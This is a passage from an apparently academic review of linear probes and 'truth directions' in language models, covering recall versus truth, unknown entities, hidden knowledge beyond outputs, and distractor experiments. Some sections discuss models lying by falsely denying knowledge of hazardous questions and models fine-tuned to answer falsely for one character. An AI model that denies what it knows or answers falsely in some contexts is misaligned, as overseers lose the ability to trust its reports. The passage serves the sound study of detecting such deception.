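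Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, rather than whether the result is true. The contrast in their table is partly built in, because they sorted the errors by how much information flowed from the name and then tested detectors that rely on the effects of that flow. But they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, and found that both mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. By layer 25, the last-token activations of unassociated errors had an average cosine of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other two groups. When little information arrives from the name, the last-token activations mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, which many prompts share.

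"Mainly" is accurate because the last-token probe scores 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations contain some information about whether a recalled answer is correct, while the answer's probability contains none. This is relevant to whether models have hidden knowledge.

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse. In one version, they paired 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors with refusals and kept 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When they trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to associated errors.

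The researchers fitted these detectors on the model's own answers about different people, not on written pairs, so fame could help them. Fame helps much less with contrast pairs, where both statements concern the same person, but associations could still mislead a truth direction. If a model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, the direction might score "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." above the same sentence with Honolulu. Testing this would require pairs in which the false statement is an error suggested by the model's own associations, and this study did not use such pairs.

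### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A probe that labels every statement true or false cannot mark one as unknown. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third label, "neither", for cases where the model's stored information doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. The tests covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and used three sets of statements, one each about city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings.

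Researchers usually can't check what was in a model's training data, so the paper's "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The model can't have learned where Staakess is, because the place doesn't exist.

The paper's method fits three linear probes, which separate true, false and "neither" statements, respectively, from all others. It uses every token in a sentence, not just the last. For each probe, a first fit finds the tokens that carry the strongest signal, keeping only those from the point where the sentence makes a definite claim (from "Latvia" onward in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"). A second fit uses those tokens as positive examples and all other tokens as negative ones. A final step converts the three probes' scores into probabilities for the three labels.

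For comparison, the paper tested three ordinary true-false probes, including the difference of means. It let them abstain by labelling a statement "neither" unless their scores clearly supported exactly one of "true" and "false". This helped less than one might expect, because the probes often classified statements with invented names as true or false with high confidence. Probes fitted with all three labels did much better.

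The failure of the ordinary probes counts against a simple picture in which true statements score high, false ones low and unknown ones in the middle. This failure is not very surprising, though, because a probe fitted without invented names has no data to determine where sentences containing them should score. If its direction aligns even slightly with some feature that invented names strongly affect, those sentences can score far from the middle. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues would fail in a similar way, since a pair made of a new subject and a new attribute would score as high as a known truth.

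The paper concludes from the successful probes that models represent "neither" as a third signal, distinct from true and false, and that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites. If they were, the is-true and is-false directions would have a cosine of −1, but the cosine was less negative in every dataset. The paper also reports the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 when they lie on one line and approaches 2 as they become perpendicular. It averaged 1.93 for the new method and 1.73 for a simpler three-label probe that reads only the last token.

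These numbers are weaker evidence for the second conclusion than they seem, because the third group alone could produce them. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 2), so that true and false are exact opposites. The difference between the true statements and the average of the other two groups is (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1). For the false statements it is (−1.5, −1). The cosine between these two directions is −0.38, far from −1, because both also point away from the "neither" group, which tilts them the same way. If the "neither" statements were at (0, 0), midway between the others, the cosine would be exactly −1.

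The paper used a different fitting method (support vector machines), so the example is only an approximation. But it suggests that the results are stronger evidence for "neither" statements lying off the line between true and false than for an asymmetry between truth and falsehood. The tokens before the claim could have a similar effect, since the method counts them as negative examples.

It is also unclear what the third signal represents. A probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar words, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", whatever the sentence claims about them. The paper's limitations section says that invented statements need further validation as a substitute for facts a model doesn't know. Real but obscure facts, such as Ye Rongguang's birthplace, would be a better test.

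### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied familiarity more directly, using sparse autoencoders to look for it in the activations at the name itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and often find that a feature is active on text about one recognisable thing.

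Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each feature, they computed the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, reading the activation at the last token of the name. To find features that generalize, they ranked each one by its worst result across the four types of entity.

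The features that best separated known from unknown entities came from the middle layers and worked on all four entity types. One known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James", the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". An unknown-entity feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A further check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

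These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of their questions. The same change reduced the attention that later layers paid to the name, especially in the parts that extract attributes. Cheang and colleagues blocked this same route, so the two studies fit together. If a model doesn't recognise a name, less information flows from it, and the model either refuses or produces an unassociated error. Associated errors occur when the model recognises the name but recalls the wrong thing about it.

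Recognising a name is different from judging a statement true. In "LeBron James was born in Akron", the activation at "James" depends only on that token and the ones before it. That activation, and any feature read from it, is therefore the same whether the sentence ends in "Akron" or "Chicago". The activation at the full stop could carry both a recognition signal and a truth signal, so a truth direction fitted there might still mix the two. Contrast pairs reduce this risk because any effect of the name that doesn't depend on the ending cancels within each pair.

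A model can also recognise an entity's name without knowing a particular fact about that entity. Ferrando and colleagues probably left out many such cases when they discarded entities that fell between their two categories.

They found a different feature that comes closer to predicting whether a particular answer will be right. They excluded refusals by a chat version of Gemma and compared its activations just before correct and incorrect answers. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary web text, it was active on phrases such as "reasons unknown", "under investigation" and "TBA", so it seems to represent something like missing information in general.

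### Directions for questions without an answer

Lavi and colleagues studied a different kind of missing information, where a supplied passage does not contain the answer to a question. To find an unanswerability direction, they computed a difference of means at every layer and at several token positions after the question. They chose the one that most increased the model's probability of replying "unanswerable" when added to the activations. They tested it on four collections of questions with passages, in a Llama and a Gemma model.

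The direction transferred well between collections. A logistic regression classifier found 30.2% fewer unanswerable questions, on average, when moved to a new collection, while the direction found only 7.4% fewer. Much of the remaining loss came from the threshold. With the threshold reset for each collection, the direction did only 2.6% worse than one fitted on that collection.

Results on one of the collections, RepLiQA, show that this direction doesn't depend on stored facts. Its passages were absent from the web, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, whether or not the passage supplies them. Directions fitted on the other three collections still separated its answerable questions from its unanswerable ones, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 81% to 92% once the threshold was reset.

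The direction still carried over to some questions without passages. F1 scores were 71% to 79% on SelfAware, which includes philosophical and subjective questions, but only 59% to 62% on CREPE, a set of questions that rest on false assumptions. Detecting a false assumption requires recognising that something is false, so the low CREPE scores suggest that an unanswerability direction is not the same as a truth direction. The partial success on SelfAware is harder to interpret, because Kamiński and colleagues found that wording alone can identify many questions that nobody can answer.

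In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate knowledge by keeping the reply constant. They used 60 general questions that a large model can answer with certainty and 60 questions about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. After every question they inserted the same denials into the model's reply, such as "I do not know the answer." They then averaged the activations over the reply for each set of questions and subtracted the average for the unknowable set from the average for the known set. Because the replies use the same words in both sets, the wording cannot account for the difference.

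They tested this knowledge direction on hazardous questions to which models had replied that they didn't know the answer. Some of these replies were lies, as earlier tests had shown that the model knew the answer, and others were honest. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the test compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials, all of them the same sentence.

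The known and unknowable questions still differed. A classifier given only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a second set that the researchers had matched more closely. They report that the direction built from the second set met all the criteria they had fixed in advance, which makes a pure wording effect less likely.

Al Zami and colleagues' design also confounds whether a reply is true with whether the model knows the answer. In the fitting examples, "I do not know the answer." is false after a question the model can answer and true after one it can't. Because of this label aliasing, the fit cannot show which of the two properties the direction tracks. The hazardous questions don't separate them either, because every lie there is both a false statement and a denial of something the model knows.

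### One axis or two?

On balance, the evidence favours at least two axes for separating "false" from "unknown", one for whether the model recognises the subject or recalls something about it, and another for whether the statement fits what it recalls. Associated errors are the clearest evidence, because recall succeeds but the answer is still wrong. A model can also recognise a name before the statement contains any claim that could be true or false. And ordinary truth probes often confidently classify statements about invented names as true or false, whereas a single well-behaved axis would place them between known truths and known falsehoods.

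A feature in a sparse autoencoder is either zero or positive, so the two ends of a single axis would appear as two features. Finding separate features for known and unknown entities therefore does not strengthen this case.

The two axes are probably not independent. A model that recalls nothing about a subject has no basis for telling a true statement about it from a false one, so the separation along the truth axis should shrink as recall weakens. Vicidomini's lower AUROC on CounterFact fits this. A middling truth score is therefore ambiguous, because it could come from an unknown fact or from a noisy reading of a known one. A separate measure of recall would help distinguish the two.

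This account is weak because it uses "unknown" for obscure people, invented cities, incomplete passages and questions that nobody can answer. In each case, the direction could be tracking something other than knowledge, such as fame, odd spelling or wording, and a direction found for one case may not apply to another. The most important case for truth directions is a familiar subject with a missing fact, which these studies tested least. A better experiment would fit a truth direction on known facts, then apply it to true and false statements about well-known people, using only facts that the model cannot produce. If the direction tracks knowledge, the scores for true and false statements should overlap almost completely, even though the model recognises every name.

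## Tests of the direction against the model's own answers

A truth direction adds information beyond a model's answers only if it identifies correct answers that the output misses. Researchers test this by comparing the direction's accuracy with an output baseline, which is the accuracy they can get from the model's answer probabilities alone. The model computes those probabilities from its activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information about truth as the output does. Researchers don't yet know how much more they contain, and the results depend heavily on which output baseline a study uses.

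### A measure of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge in a way that applies to both activations and outputs. A scoring method gives each possible answer to a question a number. Given some correct answers and some plausible wrong ones, the model's knowledge under that method is

*K* = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs).

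*K* is AUROC computed within a single question, with ties counted as failures, so a method can't raise its score by detecting which questions are easy. External methods may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average *K* than every external method.

Gekhman and colleagues used three external methods. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal method was a linear probe.

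The table shows Gemma-2-9B's scores for six answers to the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
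| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" higher than none, so *K* is 3/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so *K* is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so *K* is 1. But *K* measures only the ranking. The probe gives every answer less than an even chance of being correct, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six.

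### The evidence for a gap

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the recorded answer if it was missing, and had another language model judge which answers were correct. Averaged over three models, *K* was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external method, as it would be if *K* were 0.70 with the probe and 0.50 with the external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. P(True) was the best external method in every setting. Llama's gap was small because P(True) did much better there than the other two external methods.

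On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. But choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only to 23.7%, from 21.2% with ordinary generation. Choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. The comparison omits P(True), the strongest external method.

Most of the fitting data came from questions the model had answered correctly, with its most likely answer as the correct example and a more random sample as the wrong one. Correctness and likelihood therefore agree on nearly every fitting example (label aliasing), so the probe could have learned likelihood instead of correctness. But a probe that had learned only likelihood would not give its top rank to answers that the model almost never generates. The probe also can't have learned the test facts from its labels, because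 the fitting and test questions shared no subjects or answers.

The evidence that activations contain extra information is therefore fairly strong. The definition's requirement to beat *every* external method is harder to meet. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods, and they trained the probe on labelled answers but did not train any of the three that way.

### Error detection that is specific to a skill

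Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already compared probes with output baselines on ten datasets. They let models answer freely and found that the signal was strongest at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at those tokens detected errors on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best listed baseline. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, the probe's lead was only 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on mathematics.

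This lead mostly disappeared when they tested a probe on a dataset it wasn't fitted on. Many AUROCs were still above 0.5, but the probe rarely beat a baseline that used only the model's output scores and needed no fitting. Probes did transfer between tasks that require similar skills, namely among factual recall datasets and among common-sense reasoning datasets.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways instead of one universal way. That conclusion may be too strong, because they fitted each probe on one dataset, and probes fitted on many datasets transfer better. But their comparison weakens some of the evidence for general truth directions, because a direction can transfer to a new task just by tracking the model's confidence, which anyone can read from the output.

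They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, mainly those where the model usually answered wrongly. Part of that gain comes from how the questions were grouped. In one group, the same wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, so a majority vote is always wrong and any other way of choosing can only match or beat it. More usefully, the probe also raised accuracy over all questions together on each of the three tasks they tried.

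### Why cloze scoring makes a weak baseline

*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, describes two main ways to read a model's answer on a multiple-choice test. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers compute the probability of each answer text separately. In lettered scoring, the prompt also lists the options, labelled A, B, C and D, and researchers compare the probabilities of the letters.

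An answer's cloze score depends on its length and wording as well as on whether the model treats it as correct. Suppose a question asks who was US president when Japan surrendered in 1945, and each word is one token. The model gives "Truman" a probability of 0.30. It gives "Franklin" only 0.05, but "Delano" and "Roosevelt" are easy to predict after that, at 0.90 and 0.95. The full name has a probability of 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.043, so "Truman" scores higher. Adjusting for length means taking the cube root of 0.043, which is 0.35, and the wrong answer, Roosevelt, then scores higher. The adjustment helps on other questions, where a correct answer has a low probability because it is long, so no single rule is right every time. Different wordings of an answer, such as "Truman" and "Harry Truman", also split its probability.

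Letters avoid these problems because each one is a single token, whatever the length or wording of the option. The model can also compare the options, which it must do to judge an option like "none of the above". Lettered scoring is not always better, though, because the model has to connect each letter with its option. *OLMES* describes earlier work in which models performed much better with the cloze format. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two formats across 22 models and eight benchmarks and examines how the difference varies by task and model. A fair output baseline should therefore use whichever format works better for the model being tested.

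Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used cloze scoring, adjusted for length, as the baseline for a direction. They compute the direction from fifty questions with known answers. If *h*(*Q*, *A*) is the activation at the end of question *Q* followed by answer *A*, scaled to length one, the direction is

*v* = average over questions of [*h*(*Q*, correct answer) − average of *h*(*Q*, wrong answer)],

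which they also scale to length one. This is a difference of means over contrast pairs, with several false texts for each true one. To answer a new question, they choose the option with the highest *v · h*(*Q*, *A*).

Compared with cloze scoring, the direction's accuracy looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. On a set of science questions, the direction was more accurate than cloze scoring in five models, by 9.7 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B at the low end and 32.0 in Qwen-2.5-7B at the high end. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy was 48% by cloze scoring and 80% by the direction.

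But a direction's lead over cloze scoring is weak evidence that a model knows more than it can express, because lettered scoring might get as many questions right as the direction does. Even then, the direction could be right on some questions where the output is wrong, so some knowledge could still be hidden. The formula also uses activations from a prompt with one answer, while lettered scoring shows the model all four, so reading activations from the lettered prompt would be a closer comparison.

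The direction's lead over cloze scoring was largest on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, at 38 to 52 points. A model could plausibly have hidden knowledge there, since a model that imitates human text may repeat popular errors it could recognise. But most of the lead depended on fitting the direction on TruthfulQA itself. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted on science questions led by only 5 to 13 points. The wording of the answers could explain the difference, because correct answers to TruthfulQA questions often deny a popular claim, and a direction fitted on fifty of them could detect denials rather than truth.

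An answer-only direction tests whether the full direction relies on properties of the answer text. Researchers fit it on the answers without their questions, so it can't depend on whether an answer fits its question. If it performs nearly as well as the full direction, the full direction is probably relying on the answer text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran a similar control on logic problems, where the model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. On the easier items, a probe had an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises in the prompt and 0.817 without them, so most of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own. On false conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

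### When a threshold hides the answer

The same logic problems show that a model's answers can be no better than chance even when its output probabilities contain most of the information needed to answer correctly. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a conclusion was valid. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on types of argument absent from the fitting data.

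Villuri and colleagues then examined the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token before choosing one. They subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" and found that this margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any fitting. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered "yes" to every one.

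For example, suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. Because all four margins are above 0, the model answers "yes" every time and is right half the time, even though the valid conclusions have the higher margins. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 makes every answer right. In the real data, moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins to centre on zero.

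The margin is also a projection score, the dot product of the model's final activation with the difference between its output weights for "yes" and "no". Comparing a probe with the output therefore means comparing a direction that researchers fitted with labels to one that the model learned in training. In Qwen3-0.6B, the fitted direction's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. In Qwen3-8B, it was only 0.008 higher, though the difference was still just distinguishable from zero.

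That remainder is the part that could count as hidden knowledge. The 4B model answered 82 conclusions wrongly, and a probe was right about 52 of them, or 63%. This is better than guessing but far from a reliable way to correct the model. The probe's lead over the margin was larger when the 0.6B model had to work out where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid, a task it could only partly do. The probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the margin. With four to six moves, both were close to chance.

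A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, though it can explain many other cases in which a probe beats a model's stated answers. *K* depends only on how the scores rank the answers within a question, and moving the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

Lettered answers can also fail in a way that changing the threshold can't fix. When Villuri and colleagues told the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. The model distinguished the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but swapped the letters.

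### Trained and untrained scorers

A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled answers, while most output baselines use the model without further training. Some of a probe's lead may therefore come from learning what the test counts as correct. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked this in GPT2-XL, now a very old model. They trained the model on correct question–answer pairs and compared its new answers with a probe on the original model. The trained model was more accurate on two of three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and the probe was more accurate on the third, by 1.7 points.

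They also examined how probes and outputs disagree. In GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than the output by 0.7 points on one dataset, 4.5 on another and 20.6 on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was unsure, and only CREAK had many cases where both were confident and the probe was right. GPT-J's own accuracy on CREAK was 50.4%, about what a model would get by giving nearly every claim the same verdict. A misplaced threshold could produce that result, so even these cases are doubtful evidence of hidden knowledge. But averaging the two methods raised accuracy on science questions from 88.6% for the probe alone to 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked.

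Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions instead of judging them. A classifier trained on ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, often predicted correctness better than a probe, without access to the model's probabilities. For the 4B model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.947 under the strict definition of a correct answer, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be seen in the text without reading activations.

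*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how a probe's advantage over a baseline can shrink as the baseline improves. It tested Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. A probe on the activations during the early part of an answer predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.683. The log-probabilities alone reached 0.530, but adding features of the question raised that to 0.681. Combining these features with the activations gave 0.734, an improvement too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted correctness better still. The activations had a much larger advantage among responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, where they predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the baseline, though only 45 of those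 answers were wrong.

### Another model's activations

If a probe detects information private to a model, it should work better on that model's activations than on another's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the end of each question, before any answer, and fitted probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question.

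On the full datasets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. They improved AUROC by about 0.02 for Gemma on factual questions, but didn't help for Llama or Qwen. Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting whether the other models would succeed, so its advantage may only be due to representing questions in more detail.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding information found only in a model's own activations. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed. They therefore kept the fitted probes but scored them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. A model's own activations now did better than another model's for all three models on all three factual datasets,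 by 0.015 to 0.034. On two sets of mathematics problems, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The factual advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, which would make sense if the advantage came from recalling stored facts.

The advantage is small, and the own-activation probes predicted little, since the reported figures imply AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The selection of questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. The target model is wrong whenever the other model is right, so any private sign of the other model's success would push that probe toward the wrong prediction. This effect would also mean that models contain private information about their own success, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

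These probes also differ from a truth direction because they predict whether a model will answer correctly, before there is any statement to judge. Much of this can be predicted from the question's topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. Contrast pairs remove this advantage because both statements in a pair have the same topic.

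### What could reconcile the results

Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap on obscure facts, while Villuri and colleagues found that a probe barely beat the output margin on logic problems in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both results can be right if activations hold some extra information about facts that a model struggles to recall, and very little about questions it can answer from the prompt. The small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found for facts, but not for mathematics, fits this explanation, as does the small advantage that activations had over answer probabilities on the associated errors described in the previous section.

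Lettered scoring on the obscure facts would be a direct test. Researchers could take the answers that Gekhman and colleagues sampled, show the model each correct–wrong pair as options A and B, and compute *K* from the letters. They would need to show every pair in both orders, because models often favour one position. If the 40% gap mostly disappeared, it would have come from the earlier ways of reading the output. If it remained, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

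The scorers would also need equal training. One way is to fit a small classifier on the output scores, using the same labelled examples used to fit the probe, and test both on a kind of question not included in those examples. Orgad and colleagues' transfer results suggest that the probe would lose much of its lead, though a probe fitted on many kinds of question might keep more of it.

Model size may also matter. On the logic problems, the probe's lead over the margin nearly vanished as models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but on obscure facts Qwen3-32B's gap was about the same as the much smaller Llama's. None of these models is close to the strongest current ones, where the gap could be smaller or larger.

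In all these comparisons, nothing in particular pushed the models toward wrong answers. Lettered options and better thresholds can recover answers that a model would readily give to a better prompt, but they would not help with a model trained to answer falsely, because its output would be wrong in every format. A direction that adds almost nothing on logic problems could still be valuable for such a model, provided its reading doesn't change along with the answer.

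## Experiments with models and prompts that pull the answer away from truth

To find out whether a direction follows truth or some rival property, such as the model's answer or a character's opinion, researchers need cases where the two disagree. Such cases are rare on easy questions, so they create them by adding text to the prompt or by training a model to answer falsely. They then check whether the direction's scores match the truth or the rival property.

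If the two properties disagree in some of the data used to fit a method without labels, the experiment shows which one the method picks out when they conflict. When they disagree only in the test data, either property could explain the fit, and the experiment shows which one it picked up.

### Distracting words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues followed their proof that the CCS loss fits any classification with experiments on real models. They asked models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the altered prompts, a random half of the pairs ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". They fitted CCS, PCA and k-means, which sorts the activation differences into two clusters.

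PCA, k-means and CCS all classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts reduced their accuracy to about 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed". Many CCS probes did the same, some perfectly, although the CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains this result by noting that a model may also represent combinations of features, here the added word together with "positive" or "negative". Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so the effect of the word alone should cancel in the subtraction. But suppose one number in the activation is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Its average is zero over the "positive"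 texts and zero over the "negative" texts, so centring each group leaves it unchanged. The difference within a pair is then +2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair, which satisfies the CCS loss as well as truth would.

To fix this, Laurito and colleagues cluster the pairs by the average of their two activations, which reflects the added word but not the contrast, and then centre each cluster separately. In the example, every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has the value +1, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. On Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94, so the activations already contained the information about the reviews. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

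Farquhar and colleagues next tested the effect of a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated after each review that she thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get this result without reading a simulated belief, by detecting whether the last word of the text matched the word in Alice's opinion. One statement of her opinion was enough to mislead the methods in Chinchilla and T5, but it took several repetitions to mislead them in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

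A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. In the example questions, she named the topic of each text correctly unless it was a company, and the prompt explained that she avoided that answer because she opposed capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, while staying fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, and so did the methods in the instruction-trained T5. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the effect in three models, so this experiment is much weaker evidence than the first two.

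Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a property that competes with truth. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means. The effect was less consistent in the other models. They argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such an instruction, but the instruction might change how strongly the model represents truth.

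Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, because a random distractor differs from the labels on half of the fitting examples. Labels don't prevent label aliasing, where another feature matches the labels on every fitting example. This happens with a model's own answers when it gets every fitting question right.

### Models trained to err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models. Like the models in EleutherAI's tests of consistency, these answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model accepts "187 + 25 = 212" for Alice, but for Bob it accepts only results whose first digit is one too high, such as 312.

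They fitted probes only on prompts with Alice. As they note, the labels there describe both the correct answer and the answer the model will give, so the fit could pick up either. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob. Their measure is the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

All three AUROCs measure how well a probe detects correct answers. The floor comes from a final-layer probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a final-layer probe fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts. A probe that only followed the output would recover about 0% of the gap, and one that worked as well on Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe does on Alice's would recover 100%.

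The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which takes the activations of both texts in a pair side by side. It recovered 89% of the gap. The average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.89, so the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts was about

0.53 + 0.89 × (0.89 − 0.53) = 0.85.

In a harder test, they fitted the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and the share recovered was 75%. Across datasets, the share recovered ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on product reviews, excluding two datasets where the floor and ceiling were too close for the measure to mean much.

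Mallen and colleagues conclude that the models represent the correct answer even when they are about to give Bob's. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers chose the earliest layer where the probe came within 5% of its best above-chance performance on Alice's prompts. This rule uses no data from Bob's prompts, but they proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better, so the 89% is probably a little optimistic.

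When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on all the prompts instead of only Alice's easy ones, the share of the gap it recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. For PCA, the share fell from 54% to 36%. Mixing the contexts may have made something other than truth more prominent, much as the added words did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. For their main models, Mallen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on the hard questions, compared with 76% for the same models with added weights.

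### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

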